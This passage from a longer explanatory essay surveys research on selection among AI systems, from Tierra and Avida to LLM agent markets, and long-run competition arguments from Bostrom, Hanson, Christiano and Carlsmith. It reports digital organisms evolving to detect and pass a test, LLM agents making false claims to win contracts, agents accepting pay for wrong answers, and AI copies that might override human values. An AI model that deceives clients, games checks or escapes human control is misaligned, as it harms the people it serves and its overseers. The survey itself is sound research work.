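This share can easily fall to zero. If people sometimes restore a selfish instance by mistake, selection in the example favours some alignment only when the probability of restoring an aligned one is above about 86 per cent. Even if people always choose correctly, alignment disappears once a lineage's own ability to recover reaches about a fifth of the help that people provide.

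Selection favours complete alignment if people also give extra resources in normal times, and aligned instances receive enough more than selfish ones to make up for what they lose by helping. With 90 per cent accuracy, and if helping reduces earnings by 10 per cent, the reward would have to be at least 12.5 per cent of what a selfish instance normally earns. Such regular rewards are close to Cowen's idea of paying AI systems by results.

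People may stop checking which AI systems deserve help, because checking takes effort while everyone benefits from the resulting alignment. Lo and Zhao treat the willingness to check as a heritable human trait and find that selection removes it if the benefits are fully shared. Real societies can pay inspectors out of taxes, so this result is better read as a warning about free riding than as a prediction about human evolution.

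If selfish AI activity harms people as much as aligned activity helps them, and AI's influence can grow without limit, the human population keeps growing only if more than half of AI activity is aligned, so the 20 per cent in the example is too little. If AI lineages cannot recover from failures without people's help, a decline in the human population eventually reduces the AI population too, which gives people a chance to recover. If AI can grow fast enough on its own, the human population may shrink towards zero.

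Which of these outcomes occurs can depend on chance. In one set of 1,000 simulations with identical starting conditions but different random failures, 52 per cent of runs took no more than ten human generations to reach the level of alignment needed for lasting human growth. Early failures helped because they slowed the growth of AI while the human population was still growing and becoming more useful to AI.

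Alignment that humans established while they controlled copying can fade after they lose control. Suppose helping lowers an instance's fitness by 5 per cent, people no longer favour helpful instances, and 50 AI generations pass in one human generation. The ratio of fully aligned to selfish instances then falls to about 8 per cent of its starting value in that time.

Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 combinations of assumptions from illustrative ranges, with no regular rewards and with AI lineages unable to recover without help. In 2.4 per cent of these combinations, selection favoured enough alignment to sustain the human population. With a regular reward of 20 per cent of normal earnings, the figure rose to 36 per cent. These percentages can't be read as probabilities, because nobody has measured how often whole AI lineages fail or how accurately people would choose which ones to help. They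 suggest that regular rewards for good behaviour would work better than relying on AI systems' need to be rescued.

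## Experiments on selection in populations of AI agents

Models like Harris's start from assumptions about copying, redesign and reward. Researchers have also built populations of programs that meet Lewontin's conditions and observed how they change. They have used simple self-copying programs since about 1990, and more recently language models. Some of the newer studies involve selection, while others involve agents that learn but are described in evolutionary terms.

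### Parasites and passed tests

An ecology evolved in Thomas Ray's Tierra the first time it ran without crashing, according to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts. Ray had expected to adjust the system for years before anything interesting evolved. Tierra's programs found the next piece of code to run by looking for a matching pattern, which could be in a neighbour's code. This let parasites drop their own copying instructions, which made them shorter and faster to copy, so they spread. Some hosts then evolved patterns that the parasites could not match, and "hyper-parasites" evolved that used the parasites' processing time to copy themselves.

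Avida is a later system of the same kind. One of its developers, Charles Ofria, wanted to study how organisms cope with mutation without letting them evolve to copy themselves faster. The system tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the test always supplied the same inputs and organisms evolved to stop copying when they received them. When Ofria made the inputs random, organisms evolved to do the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time, so some passed the test by chance. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage in the main environment.

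The episode resembles the gradual, unnoticed growth of deceit that Boudry and Friederich discuss, but the organisms had no goals. Ofria discovered it because he was also measuring copying rates outside the test.

Digital organisms also evolved complicated functions. In one Avida experiment, about half the populations evolved code that checks whether two 32-bit numbers are equal, and two of the lineages evolved it through mutations that halved their fitness. But *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* (2005) reports that adaptation in Tierra and similar systems grows for a while and then levels off. None of these systems has kept producing novelty the way life has.

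### A market for arithmetic

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with language models in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Each run had 20 agents, which all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

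Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, errors were free, but the agent paid 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) it produced. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the program deleted it and chose a parent at random from the five most profitable survivors. Claude then rewrote the parent's prompt "with variation", and a new agent started with that prompt.

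The agents could not improve their results by planning or learning, because the researchers never told them how the market paid and gave them no feedback and no memory of earlier rounds. The model that rewrote the prompts had no information about the market either, whereas AlphaEvolve's language models work from programs that have already scored well.

To break even, an agent had to be right 80 per cent of the time in the first market or use no more than 100 tokens per answer in the second. The first agents were right about 37 per cent of the time and used about 310 tokens per answer. A typical first agent therefore lost more than 200 units a round in either market and went bankrupt in about five rounds. The table shows averages over ten runs of each market and ten of a neutral condition without payments.

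| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founders with descendants at the end, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 |
| Tokens charged | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 |

Where errors were costly, the evolved prompts contained instructions such as "Double-check your calculations". Where tokens were costly, one prompt began "You are a silent calculator" and another included "Silence is mandatory". By the last round, the average agent in the first market was earning about 70 units a round. The average agent in the second was still losing about 60, so that population was probably still adapting.

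### Selection or biased rewriting?

Rewriting can change a population even without selection. If a language model tends to make instructions more careful when it rewrites them, accuracy will rise over the generations, just as forgetful learners simplified the songs in Nettle's second simulation. To test for this, the program in the neutral condition removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen parents. Success did not affect which agents were removed or copied, so the selection term of the Price equation was zero on average, and any consistent change had to come from the transmission term.

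Accuracy in the neutral condition rose from 38 to 67 per cent, but the rise was not statistically significant after correcting for the paper's twelve tests (p = 0.117, or 0.039 before the correction). Because there were only ten runs, the lack of significance is weak evidence that rewriting has no bias, and Pilgrim and colleagues do not rule out a bias.

The market that fined errors showed a 57-point rise and ended 27 points above the neutral condition. The 27-point difference was significant and is a better first estimate of what selection added than the full rise. It may be too low, because the neutral condition replaced two agents a round, compared with 0.74 in the market, so any bias in the rewriting had more chances to act there. The market's increase in token use was not significantly larger than the neutral condition's, so it may not be due to selection.

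The market that charged for tokens provides the strongest evidence for selection. It replaced agents at almost the same rate as the neutral condition, but accuracy ended 57 points lower. If rewriting did raise accuracy, selection more than offset the gain.

The lineages are also evidence of selection. In eight of the ten runs with token charges, every agent in the last round descended from a single founder. The neutral condition also lost about 13 of its 20 founding lines by chance, so lost lineages alone are not a sign of selection. But no neutral run ended with only one line, and the largest line made up 32 per cent of the final population on average, compared with 93 per cent where tokens were charged. A population descended mostly from one founder has little inherited variety left if prices change. In this experiment, a few rewrites could probably restore careful prompts, but a population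 that varied less easily might be unable to adapt.

### Why accuracy collapsed

The second market neither rewarded nor penalized accuracy, yet accuracy fell by nearly three-quarters. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use were correlated at 0.82. Language models do long calculations more reliably when they write out the steps, so prompts that suppressed the steps saved tokens but produced wrong answers.

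Biologists call such traits correlated, because selection on one also changes the other, as with the finches' bills and the Holstein cows' fertility. Here selection acted directly only on token use, but accuracy fell too.

The correlation was almost as high in the neutral condition (0.78), so it came from the model and the task, not from selection. An agent with a calculator would not need to write out the steps, so the same charge might do no harm. A company would have to know which traits are correlated in the model it uses to predict the side effects of a charge. The link between written reasoning and accuracy was well known before the experiment, but other links may not be.

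Pilgrim and colleagues compare the silent agents with Hendrycks's selfish AI systems because the agents took payment for useless answers. This behavior fits Hendrycks's broad definition of selfishness, but it is not evidence for the narrower and more worrying claim that selection will produce systems that resist their operators.

### Cooperation across generations

An earlier experiment lacked a neutral condition, which makes its results harder to interpret. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 agents play a game in which donors chose how much of their resources to give away and recipients got double that amount. Each agent started with 10 units. If everyone always gave everything, the average after 12 rounds would be 30,720 units, but any single agent does better in the short run by keeping its units. Donors could see how much the recipient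 had given in the previous round, and some of what the recipient's earlier partners had given.

After each generation, the richest half of the agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then wrote modified strategies. Over ten generations, average resources rose among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell slightly among those based on GPT-4o, and did not reliably increase among those based on Gemini 1.5 Flash. All three models are now old. Among the Claude agents, cooperation grew in the three runs where the first generation gave away at least 50 per cent on average, and failed in the two that began at 44 and 47 per cent.

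Selection is only one possible cause of the trend. Vallinder and Hughes told the agents that the best half would survive, so newcomers could reason about how to succeed, which is guided variation. Newcomers in the best Claude run were also often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while GPT-4o's newcomers were often less generous. The researchers acknowledge that such a bias could explain part of the trend. In six out of ten generations of that Claude run, the survivors were more generous than the agents the program removed. Chance alone would produce at least six more than a third of the time, so this is little evidence that selection favoured generosity.

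A further version let donors give up some of their own resources to reduce a recipient's by twice as much. Claude's agents used this option in only 0.06 per cent of encounters and ended up with more resources than they had without it, while Gemini's agents used it in 14 per cent and ended up with far fewer. The same survival rule led to different results because training had given the models' agents different habits before selection began.

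### Users who copy successful assistants

People often choose an AI system because it works well for someone they know. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who choose this way. Each user has an assistant based on one of three models and tells it to be either collective (to put the group first) or selfish. The models had written 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game, and turned them into code.

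After several games, each user compares results with one randomly chosen peer and copies the peer's model and attitude with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(peer's payoff − own payoff)))

where payoffs run from 0 to 1. A user copies an equally successful peer half the time, and one who did better by 0.2 about 55 per cent of the time. Users don't copy the strategy itself, which they can't see. They draw a new one written by the same model for the same attitude. A brilliant strategy therefore dies with its user's setup, and selection can act only on how well each combination does on average.

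In the public goods game, each player keeps or contributes a unit, and the group shares double the total contributed. In the collective risk game, everyone gets a benefit only if at least half the players contribute. In the resource game, players harvest a stock that regrows only if they leave enough of it. The table gives averages at the end of 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0 per cent at the worst possible group total and 100 per cent at the best.

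| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Random changes of attitude went equally often in both directions, so without selection about half the users would have been collective on average. Copying bias therefore does not explain the decline in large groups. Group size matters because a player in the public goods game who contributes one unit gets back half of it in a group of four, but only about 0.03 of it in a group of 64. Small groups also differ more from one another. If half of all users are collective, one in 16 groups of four consists entirely of collective users and does very well, which gives others a reason to copy its members.

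The simulation models users as equations, with no brand loyalty, no switching costs and no interest beyond their payoff. Their assistants are anonymous and cannot negotiate. Willis and colleagues present the results as a guide to where such pressures lead, not as a forecast. The simulation shows how selection can produce an outcome that nobody wants, even though each user chooses freely and can see which assistants bring the highest payoffs.

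### Agents that learn under competition

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents compete for contracts. In one of their 50 scenarios, a client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder charges $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs 10 days but charges $6,500. Neither can honestly promise what the client wants, and the client, played by GPT-4o, cannot check their claims.

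After one session, an agent reviews it and rewrites its own instructions. When the researchers said nothing about deception, this rewriting raised GPT-5's success rate from 6 to 48 per cent, and five other models also won more contracts. All six made false claims more often afterwards, but they had done so in at least 84 per cent of sessions before any rewriting. GPT-5's share of sessions with false claims rose only from 94 to 98 per cent, so most of its gain seems to come from making better bids or more convincing false claims, not from deceiving more often.

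Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning one that rare alternatives cannot displace once it is common. Their experiment can't establish this, because it has no population in which one strategy could displace another. Each agent revises its own instructions and leaves no copies, which is learning rather than selection. Some agents also did very well when the researchers advised them to win honestly. Gemini won every contract in a smaller set of scenarios, although about 40 per cent of turns still contained a false claim.

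Selection and learning are harder to separate in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025). Two small open models wrote pairs of sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts. Twenty simulated readers chose between the messages in each pair, and the researchers trained each model on the winning messages and, in one version, on the readers' comments as well. The readers selected messages, while the models changed through gradient descent and did not compete with each other to be copied.

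Harmful content increased in nine of ten combinations of model and measure, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. The largest increase was in disinformation in social media posts by the model Qwen, which rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts after one kind of training, while the share fell for the other model, Llama. Qwen's posts after that training won 57.5 per cent of comparisons with those of its untrained version. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, so its gains did not depend entirely on simulated readers.

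Harmful behaviour did not always cause the success. After the simpler kind of training, Qwen's sales pitches misrepresented products 1.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.9 per cent, but won almost no more comparisons. The training may have made the pitches more exaggerated in general, with false claims as a side effect, much as wrong answers were a side effect of silence in the arithmetic market.

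### From simulated to real markets

The five studies differ in what carries over from one stage to the next, and in who decides what succeeds:

| Study | What is inherited or kept | What is selected | Who sets the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | A rewritten system prompt | Solvent and profitable agents | The experimenters, through prices |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Advice from survivors | The richest half of the agents | The experimenters |
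| Willis and colleagues | A choice of model and attitude | Setups with higher payoffs | Simulated users, by a fixed formula |
| Ying and colleagues | One agent's revised instructions | Bids, but not agents | A simulated client |
| El and Zou | A model's changed parameters | Messages | Simulated readers |

In the first three studies, the experimenters built in variation, inheritance and unequal success. The results can therefore show what selection does once these conditions hold, but they cannot settle the dispute over how soon AI systems will evolve outside human control. Competition alone does not meet these conditions. In the survival game in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026), agents starve when food is scarce, but no strategy passes from one game to the next, so deaths in one game cannot improve the strategies used in the next.

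The arithmetic market is realistic in some ways, since companies do pay for tokens, drop agents that lose money and reuse prompts that work. They could easily repeat this 25 times in a year without anyone intending to breed agents. The market's least realistic feature is that the customer keeps paying full price even though nine out of ten answers are wrong.

The final averages can be used to estimate how much checking would prevent the collapse. The careful agents used 443 tokens and were wrong 6 per cent of the time, while the silent ones used 160 tokens and were wrong 90 per cent of the time. The silent agents therefore used 283 fewer tokens per answer but made 0.84 more errors. Suppose a market charged agents 1 unit per token and fined them 500 units for each error that customers caught. Careful agents would do better only if customers caught more than 67 per cent of errors. If tokens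 cost a tenth as much, catching 7 per cent would be enough. Error-prone agents that use few tokens are therefore most likely to spread where computing is expensive compared with the penalty for mistakes, or where customers can rarely tell that an answer is wrong.

Real companies can also edit a prompt after noticing that its answers are bad, which the experiment ruled out. Such corrections could outweigh selection if someone measures the relevant trait, but a company that tracks only its costs could go wrong in the same way as the simulated market.

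Selection in these experiments also created very little new behavior. Before the first bankruptcy, training had already given Claude the ability to work carefully or to guess. The market only determined which behavior became common, and did so within 25 rounds.

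## What long competition would favour

The experiments with AI agents lasted at most 2,000 generations, and a person had written the rule for success in each one. Real competition among AI systems, or among groups that use them, could last for centuries or longer under rules that nobody chose. Differences too small to notice at the start could then decide the outcome. Some writers fear such competition would remove most of what people value. Others think good aims need not put a competitor at a disadvantage, or that growth will end before small differences matter much.

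### A tenth of a percentage point

Suppose two groups start with equal wealth and earn 5 per cent a year on it. The first spends 3.0 per cent of its wealth each year and grows by 2.0 per cent. The second spends 3.1 per cent, perhaps because its members take longer holidays, and grows by 1.9 per cent. After t years, the second group's wealth as a fraction of the first's is

(1.019 / 1.020)^t

In the first year, the second group's share of their combined wealth falls by 0.025 percentage points. The second group has 91% of the first's wealth after a century, 37% after 1,000 years, and about 0.005% after 10,000 years.

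The second group never becomes poorer, and its wealth grows about 150 million-fold in 1,000 years. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, therefore distinguishes two senses of being outcompeted. Rivals may take a group's resources until it dies out, or the group may survive, perhaps with as many members as before, but with an ever smaller share of the world. He doubts that a slower group could protect its property forever. He would count even the milder outcome as a disaster, because the faster group would use up resources that the slower group would have put to better use.

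The arithmetic assumes that both groups keep their habits throughout, that the second group can't save more without giving up what it values, and that growth never ends. Most of the replies reject one of these assumptions.

### Does evolution tend towards the good?

Life began with microbes and later produced animals with minds, language and music. Bostrom uses the term "Panglossian view", after the incurable optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*, for confidence that this trend will continue. He has two objections to this view.

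Past progress may have been luck. Suppose that on 99.9 per cent of the planets where life starts, it dies out before any creature can think about its origins. Creatures that do think about their origins, on the remaining planets, will still look back on an unbroken record of progress. They would see that record whether or not progress was likely, so they can't tell from the record alone how likely it was.

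Even a reliable trend can depend on conditions that later change. Love, play and curiosity helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but they may not help in an economy of minds that engineers can copy and take apart. Bostrom describes two ways this could go wrong, both involving "uploads", which are human minds run on computers from detailed brain scans.

In the first scenario, uploads begin to buy mental skills instead of using their own. One stops doing arithmetic and rents an arithmetic module, another hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and a third lets an executive module run its life. More efficient rivals outcompete uploads that insist on doing everything themselves. Eventually the economy might consist of modules that work together very productively, though neither the modules nor any combination of them would be conscious. Such an economy could be rich and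 technologically advanced without benefiting anyone.

In the second scenario, workers remain conscious, but selection favours those who do nothing except work. They have no jokes, friendships, sport or art, and spend their lives on repetitive tasks that slightly improve some measure of output.

Some apparently useless traits and behaviour help animals compete. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is healthy enough to grow one, and human art and humour may have served a similar purpose. Bostrom doubts that this would preserve art and humour. Many such displays attract mates, which uploads would not need because they reproduce by copying. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly would give better evidence of its abilities than a poem. Displays that use up resources can also have no value in themselves. Kwakiutl chiefs on the north-west coast of America, for example, competed by publicly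 destroying their own wealth.

Bostrom claims only that nobody has good grounds for ruling out either scenario, not that either is likely. The first depends on whether a mind can lose consciousness without losing ability, which is unknown. He also accepts that modules might work well only when fitted to one another, in which case the most efficient minds could be about as complex as human ones.

### Emulated workers

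Robin Hanson worked out the economics of uploads in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) and again in *The Age of Em* (2016), where he calls them emulations. It takes about 25 years to raise and train a lawyer, but an emulated lawyer could be copied in minutes. If each one earns $50,000 a year and the computer that runs it costs $5,000, every owner gains by making another copy. The copies then compete for work until the wage falls to about the $5,000 it costs to run one.

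Over the past two centuries, incomes rose because economies grew faster than populations. Emulations that multiplied rapidly would reverse this trend. If a thousand emulations doubled in number every week, there would be more than eight billion after 23 weeks, while an economy growing by 3 per cent a year would expand by little more than 1 per cent in that time. As Bostrom points out, a government that guaranteed every emulation an income and let them copy themselves freely would soon go bankrupt.

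Settling space would not keep incomes up for long either. The volume that colonists could reach at almost the speed of light grows with the cube of time. After 10,000 years of expansion, that volume would take another 2,600 years to double, while a population growing by just 1 per cent a year doubles every 70 years.

Hanson's emulations spend most of their time working, but he expects most of them to find their lives worth living. A subsistence wage buys computing power and electricity, so an emulation need not be hungry or in pain. He also expects emulations to stay recognisably human, because he assumes engineers can copy a brain long before they understand it well enough to redesign it. Bostrom's first scenario begins once such redesign is possible.

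### Colonists who spend everything on speed

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) applies similar reasoning to the settlement of space. In its model, probes land at a star, build a colony and launch more probes. The first to arrive keeps the star, since a claim to an empty star seems hard to enforce against probes travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. Colonies behave differently, and their descendants inherit some of those differences. Eventually, the colonists at the leading edge will be those whose ancestors had the highest average speed, counting the time they spent at each star.

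Suppose each colony at the edge launches enough probes to found two new colonies. A colony that aims to found only one can launch fewer probes and send them sooner, so its descendants will pull ahead. At a stable leading edge, therefore, only one probe from each colony survives on average, however many it launches, and the colonists have given up all their potential growth in numbers for speed.

They also devote many resources to making probes tough. If one ordinary probe in a trillion survives a journey, halving the risk per light-year raises the chance of survival to its square root, one in a million. Halving the risk again raises it to one in a thousand. A thousand of the toughest probes would therefore produce as many survivors, on average, as a trillion ordinary ones.

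This result can arise without anyone wanting it. Hanson's essay *The Great Filter* observes that colonists who travel too slowly, stay too long or choose not to reproduce are outnumbered by others. But selection needs many generations to work, and *Space races* points out that colonists who travel very far in each step would go through few. Crossing a billion light-years takes 100 million generations in steps of ten light-years, but only ten generations in steps of 100 million light-years. Coordination could also prevent the race. In Hanson's *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), the future mix of colonists' "personalities" depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

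Selection might eventually change what the winners want. A commenter on Hanson's post *On Evolved Values* (2021) agreed that evolution will probably produce beings that consciously try to maximise their long-run fitness. But the commenter warned against equating this with having more descendants, because the right measure of fitness will depend on how those beings reproduce.

### Patience with any aim

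Paul Christiano argued in 2013 that selection would not favour selfish aims over others among agents who plan far ahead, because anyone who cares about the distant future should save, expand and defend what they have, whatever they want to do with it later. In the growth example, the group that saved more has 2.7 times as much wealth after 1,000 years. A group that wants as much music as possible could therefore save at the higher rate for that long and then pay for far more concerts.

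Christiano gives two reasons why selection has not favoured patience so far. First, animals act on short-term drives rather than planning for distant goals, so the ones that multiply tend to be those with a drive to multiply. Second, people plan somewhat better, but they can't copy their values into their children, and a charitable foundation has to hire staff who have their own values. AI systems might be able both to plan for distant goals and to pass on their values intact. Selection would then favour patience, which Christiano expects to help altruists because most selfish wishes concern the near future.

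His argument is strong against the claim that only greedy agents can win, but it works only if values last. Suppose that each year one member in 1,000 of a patient, altruistic group comes to value growth for its own sake, and none changes back. After 1,000 years, only 37 per cent of the original members' lineages would still have the old values, a loss about as large as the one caused by slower growth.

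Patient agents must eventually spend their resources, or their aims will make no difference to the world. Once they start spending, they fall behind any rival who keeps saving. Waiting therefore helps them only if it eventually becomes safe to stop competing.

### When growth ends

Growth will probably end long before the 10,000 years in the example. At 2 per cent a year, 10,000 years of growth multiplies a quantity by about 10^86, whereas the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Humanity now uses about 20 trillion watts of power. If that grew by 2 per cent a year, it would equal the Sun's output in about 1,540 years. People might find ways to produce more value from the same energy, but hardly enough to sustain growth for thousands more years.

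If growth stopped after 1,540 years, the group that spent more would hold about 18 per cent of the combined wealth rather than one part in 18,000. With secure property rights, it could keep that share and spend it on whatever it valued. Slightly slower growth would then do limited harm, although growing a full percentage point slower would still leave the group with almost nothing.

Selection can continue without growth, however. A forest can stay the same size while one kind of tree replaces another. If groups can still conquer, cheat or buy out their neighbours, those that do so successfully will expand at the others' expense. The end of growth protects a slower group only if it also ends the transfer of resources between groups. Colonists at a distant frontier may also keep competing to expand long after the older regions have stopped growing.

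### Aims that carry a cost

In a July 2025 talk called "Can goodness compete?", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined how far the argument for patience holds. He accepts that biological humans will be unable to compete as workers once AI is advanced enough. But AI systems guided by human values could do the work, just as parents can hire a guard stronger than themselves to protect their children. To isolate the remaining problem, he supposes that engineers have learned to make AI systems pursue whatever aims the engineers choose.

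Competition could still waste resources. Two countries may build huge arsenals although both would prefer small ones, and space colonists may burn up stars in a race they would all rather run more slowly. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about avoiding this waste, because everyone gains from an agreement and better technology may make agreements easier to enforce.

Carlsmith worries more about competitors that like the race itself. He imagines "locusts", which want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, and might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. Christiano's argument relies on what he later called the strategy-stealing assumption, that agents with good values can copy any strategy their rivals use to gain resources. But an agent that wanted to use the galaxy, even for making paper clips, would not copy the locusts, because burning the galaxy would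 destroy what the agent was competing for. Nor would the locusts agree to a slower race, since they prefer the fast one.

At half the speed of light, a journey of a billion light-years takes two billion years. Travelling 1 per cent faster saves about 20 million years, which is plenty of time to use up the resources at the destination before a slower traveller arrives.

More ordinary aims can also be a handicap. An agent that refuses to lie has fewer options than one willing to lie, as in Hendrycks's example of the two companies. An agent that protects fragile human bodies gives its enemies an easy target, and one that stops to ask whether a plan is right may lose to a rival that never asks. Postponing consumption doesn't remove these disadvantages, because they come from how an agent competes, not how much it saves.

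How much would be lost depends partly on whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in space warfare. One reader of the talk thought there was perhaps an 80 per cent chance that defenders would, and inferred that leaving locusts alone would lose about 20 per cent of the future's expected value. The 80 per cent is only a guess, and a strong defence would not protect places that nobody had reached yet.

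Carlsmith also warns against assuming that a world of locusts would be worthless. The locusts would need intelligence to build spaceships and solve new problems, and consciousness may come with any mind that can model itself and its surroundings. In that case Bostrom's first scenario could not happen, though the second still could. Carlsmith is more doubtful about pleasure and beauty, and he thinks unlimited competition could plausibly turn out very badly. He favours some limits on it, despite the dangers of giving anyone the power to impose them.

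### Would competition favour cooperation?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge is more hopeful in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026). Human kindness came from long and ruthless competition, so competition cannot always destroy it. Groups whose members helped one another beat individuals who fought alone, and anger at cheats kept the groups together. Other mammals also form friendships, play and explore, which suggests these drives are not unique to humans.

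He also questions the idea that competition makes everything alike. Plankton compete fiercely in water that is much the same everywhere, yet they remain extremely diverse. No organism has enough energy to be best at everything, and when one type becomes common, others can gain by specialising against it. If a new type has a 10 per cent advantage when it is rare, and loses two percentage points of that for every tenth of the population it makes up, it will stop spreading when it makes up half the population.

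Cooperation depends on conditions that AI systems may not meet. Suppose that an honest deal is worth 3 to each of two agents, that cheating is worth 5 to the cheat, and that the victim never deals with a cheat again. If each honest deal leads to another with probability q, honesty is worth

3 / (1 − q)

on average, which is more than 5 only if q is above 40 per cent. An agent that can return under a new name can ignore this calculation, and so can one so powerful that its victims have to keep dealing with it. Millidge accordingly lists roughly equal power, repeated dealings and a memory for reputations among the conditions for human-like values.

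Limited intelligence is also on his list. People follow rules such as "do not steal" partly because they can't work out in every case whether stealing would benefit them. An AI system that could work this out might cooperate almost all the time without having anything a philosopher would call a value. AI systems might also read one another's minds and make cheating impossible, or merge instead of trading.

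A commenter on the LessWrong version of Millidge's talk worried that calling such widely shared drives "human values" in the usual sense was a sleight of hand. The objection matters most to anyone who expects those values to protect humans, because Hendrycks noted that reciprocity works only while people have something to offer. Millidge's argument gives a reason to think a world of identical, friendless maximisers is less likely, but AIs might form friendships that exclude humans.

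### Selection among larger groups

Cooperation can go so far that the cooperating parts stop competing with one another. Biologists call such events major transitions, a term from a 1995 book by John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, a co-author of the paper on evolvable AI. Genes joined into chromosomes, single cells formed animals, and insects formed colonies in which most members never breed. Selection then acted mainly on the larger unit. A skin cell that divides as fast as it can produces a cancer, and its descendants normally die with the body.

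Carl Shulman suggested in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that copying could favour brain emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for their group. A worker willing to be deleted after an eight-hour shift can be replaced by a rested copy saved that morning, so the same computer can work around the clock. Most people would refuse these terms, but someone who cared more about the group of copies than about any one copy might accept. Employers would buy more copies of that person. Hamilton's rule also favours such sacrifices among exact copies.

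Copies that trust one another also have less need for contracts, guards and supervision. Their experiences would gradually make them different, but frequent restarts from the same saved version would limit the differences. Shulman thought superorganisms made of such copies might be better at overriding human values and at solving problems that require many parties to keep an agreement.

Superorganisms would not end selection, but they might make it much weaker. A billion competing individuals provide plenty of variation and many births and deaths. If they belonged to 50 superorganisms that each lasted for centuries, there would be little variation and few births and deaths for selection to act on, and luck would matter more. A single superorganism, or singleton, would have no rivals, so there would be no selection between superorganisms.

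### Humans and AI as one evolving unit

The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey argues in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) that humans and AI could combine as two microbes once did to form the complex cells of plants and animals. One microbe took in the other, whose descendants became mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy. Most of the examples so far are of similar units joining together, but these microbes were of unrelated kinds. The human and AI partners would need a shared inheritance, so that a successful pair left new pairs that resembled it.

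An outside rule can supply this inheritance before the partners have evolved it. Rainey's group put equal numbers of red and green bacteria into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours, they discarded half the wells and used cells from each remaining well to start two new ones. When they kept wells at random, the faster-growing green cells had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they kept the wells with the most even mixture, both colours survived. Selection among wells had overcome selection among cells, even though the bacteria could not reproduce as a pair.

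Rainey imagines a law that gives every child an AI device and copies onto it what the parents' devices have learned. Families whose devices helped them raise more children would pass on both their genes and their software. Over many generations, people and devices might come to depend on each other so completely that the law would no longer be needed.

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) compares this with two other routes. AI systems that never reproduce, including today's large language models, can influence which people have children but do not form a lineage with them. AI systems that replicate by themselves, like those Müller and colleagues fear, could enter a partnership as an independent species would.

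AI systems do not currently meet the requirement of shared inheritance. Parents hand down phones and subscriptions, but millions of unrelated families use the same few models, which companies replace every year or two. A child's AI system therefore resembles a stranger's about as much as it resembles the parents'. Even Rainey's law might not be enough. If general updates replaced a fifth of a device's inherited content each year, only 0.2 per cent would remain after a human generation of 28 years. Selection on families could then accumulate almost no change, while companies could redesign every device within hours.

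Businesses come closer. Rainey points out that a firm could store its routines, training methods and decisions in an AI system, copy the system to a new place and recruit people there. The new firm would resemble its parent, and competition could favour the types of firm that copied themselves best. However, the AI system would carry nearly all of the inheritance. The workers would be recruits, not offspring, and a firm would keep those who followed the system's instructions.

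Rainey and Michael Hochberg warned in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) that the partner that starts such a union may not end up in charge of it. The microbes that became mitochondria lost most of their genes and now work under the control of the cell's nucleus. Unlike mitochondria, people in an AI-run firm could resign, but this would protect them only while they had another way to make a living.

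## Whether selection could be stopped

Selection would stop if any of Lewontin's three conditions (variation, heredity and differential reproduction) disappeared. Engineers could copy AI systems so exactly that no new variants arise, or build them so that any altered copy fails and passes nothing on. Or an authority could make all variants multiply at the same rate.

### Copying without errors

Computers can copy a file far more accurately than cells copy DNA, because they can compare several copies and correct any that disagree. Suppose that each copy of a file has one wrong bit in every million, at random places. A computer keeps three copies and, for each bit, uses the value that at least two of them share. The result is wrong only if two or more copies have an error in the same place. If p is the error rate, the chance of this is

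3p²(1 − p) + p³

which is about three in a trillion when p is one in a million. A single copy of a file of a trillion bits would contain about a million errors, and the voted version would contain about three. With five copies, at least three must be wrong in the same place, and the expected number of errors in the whole file falls to 0.00001.

Computers that correct a file by majority vote among its copies have to repeat the vote before too many errors build up. If a tenth of the bits in each copy were already wrong, a vote among three copies would still leave 2.8 per cent wrong. But suppose a trillion-bit file is kept in five copies, each copy picks up one error per million bits a year, and a computer repairs them annually. The file would then gain about ten errors in a million years. With seven copies, the chance of even one error in a billion years would be only about 3.5 per cent.

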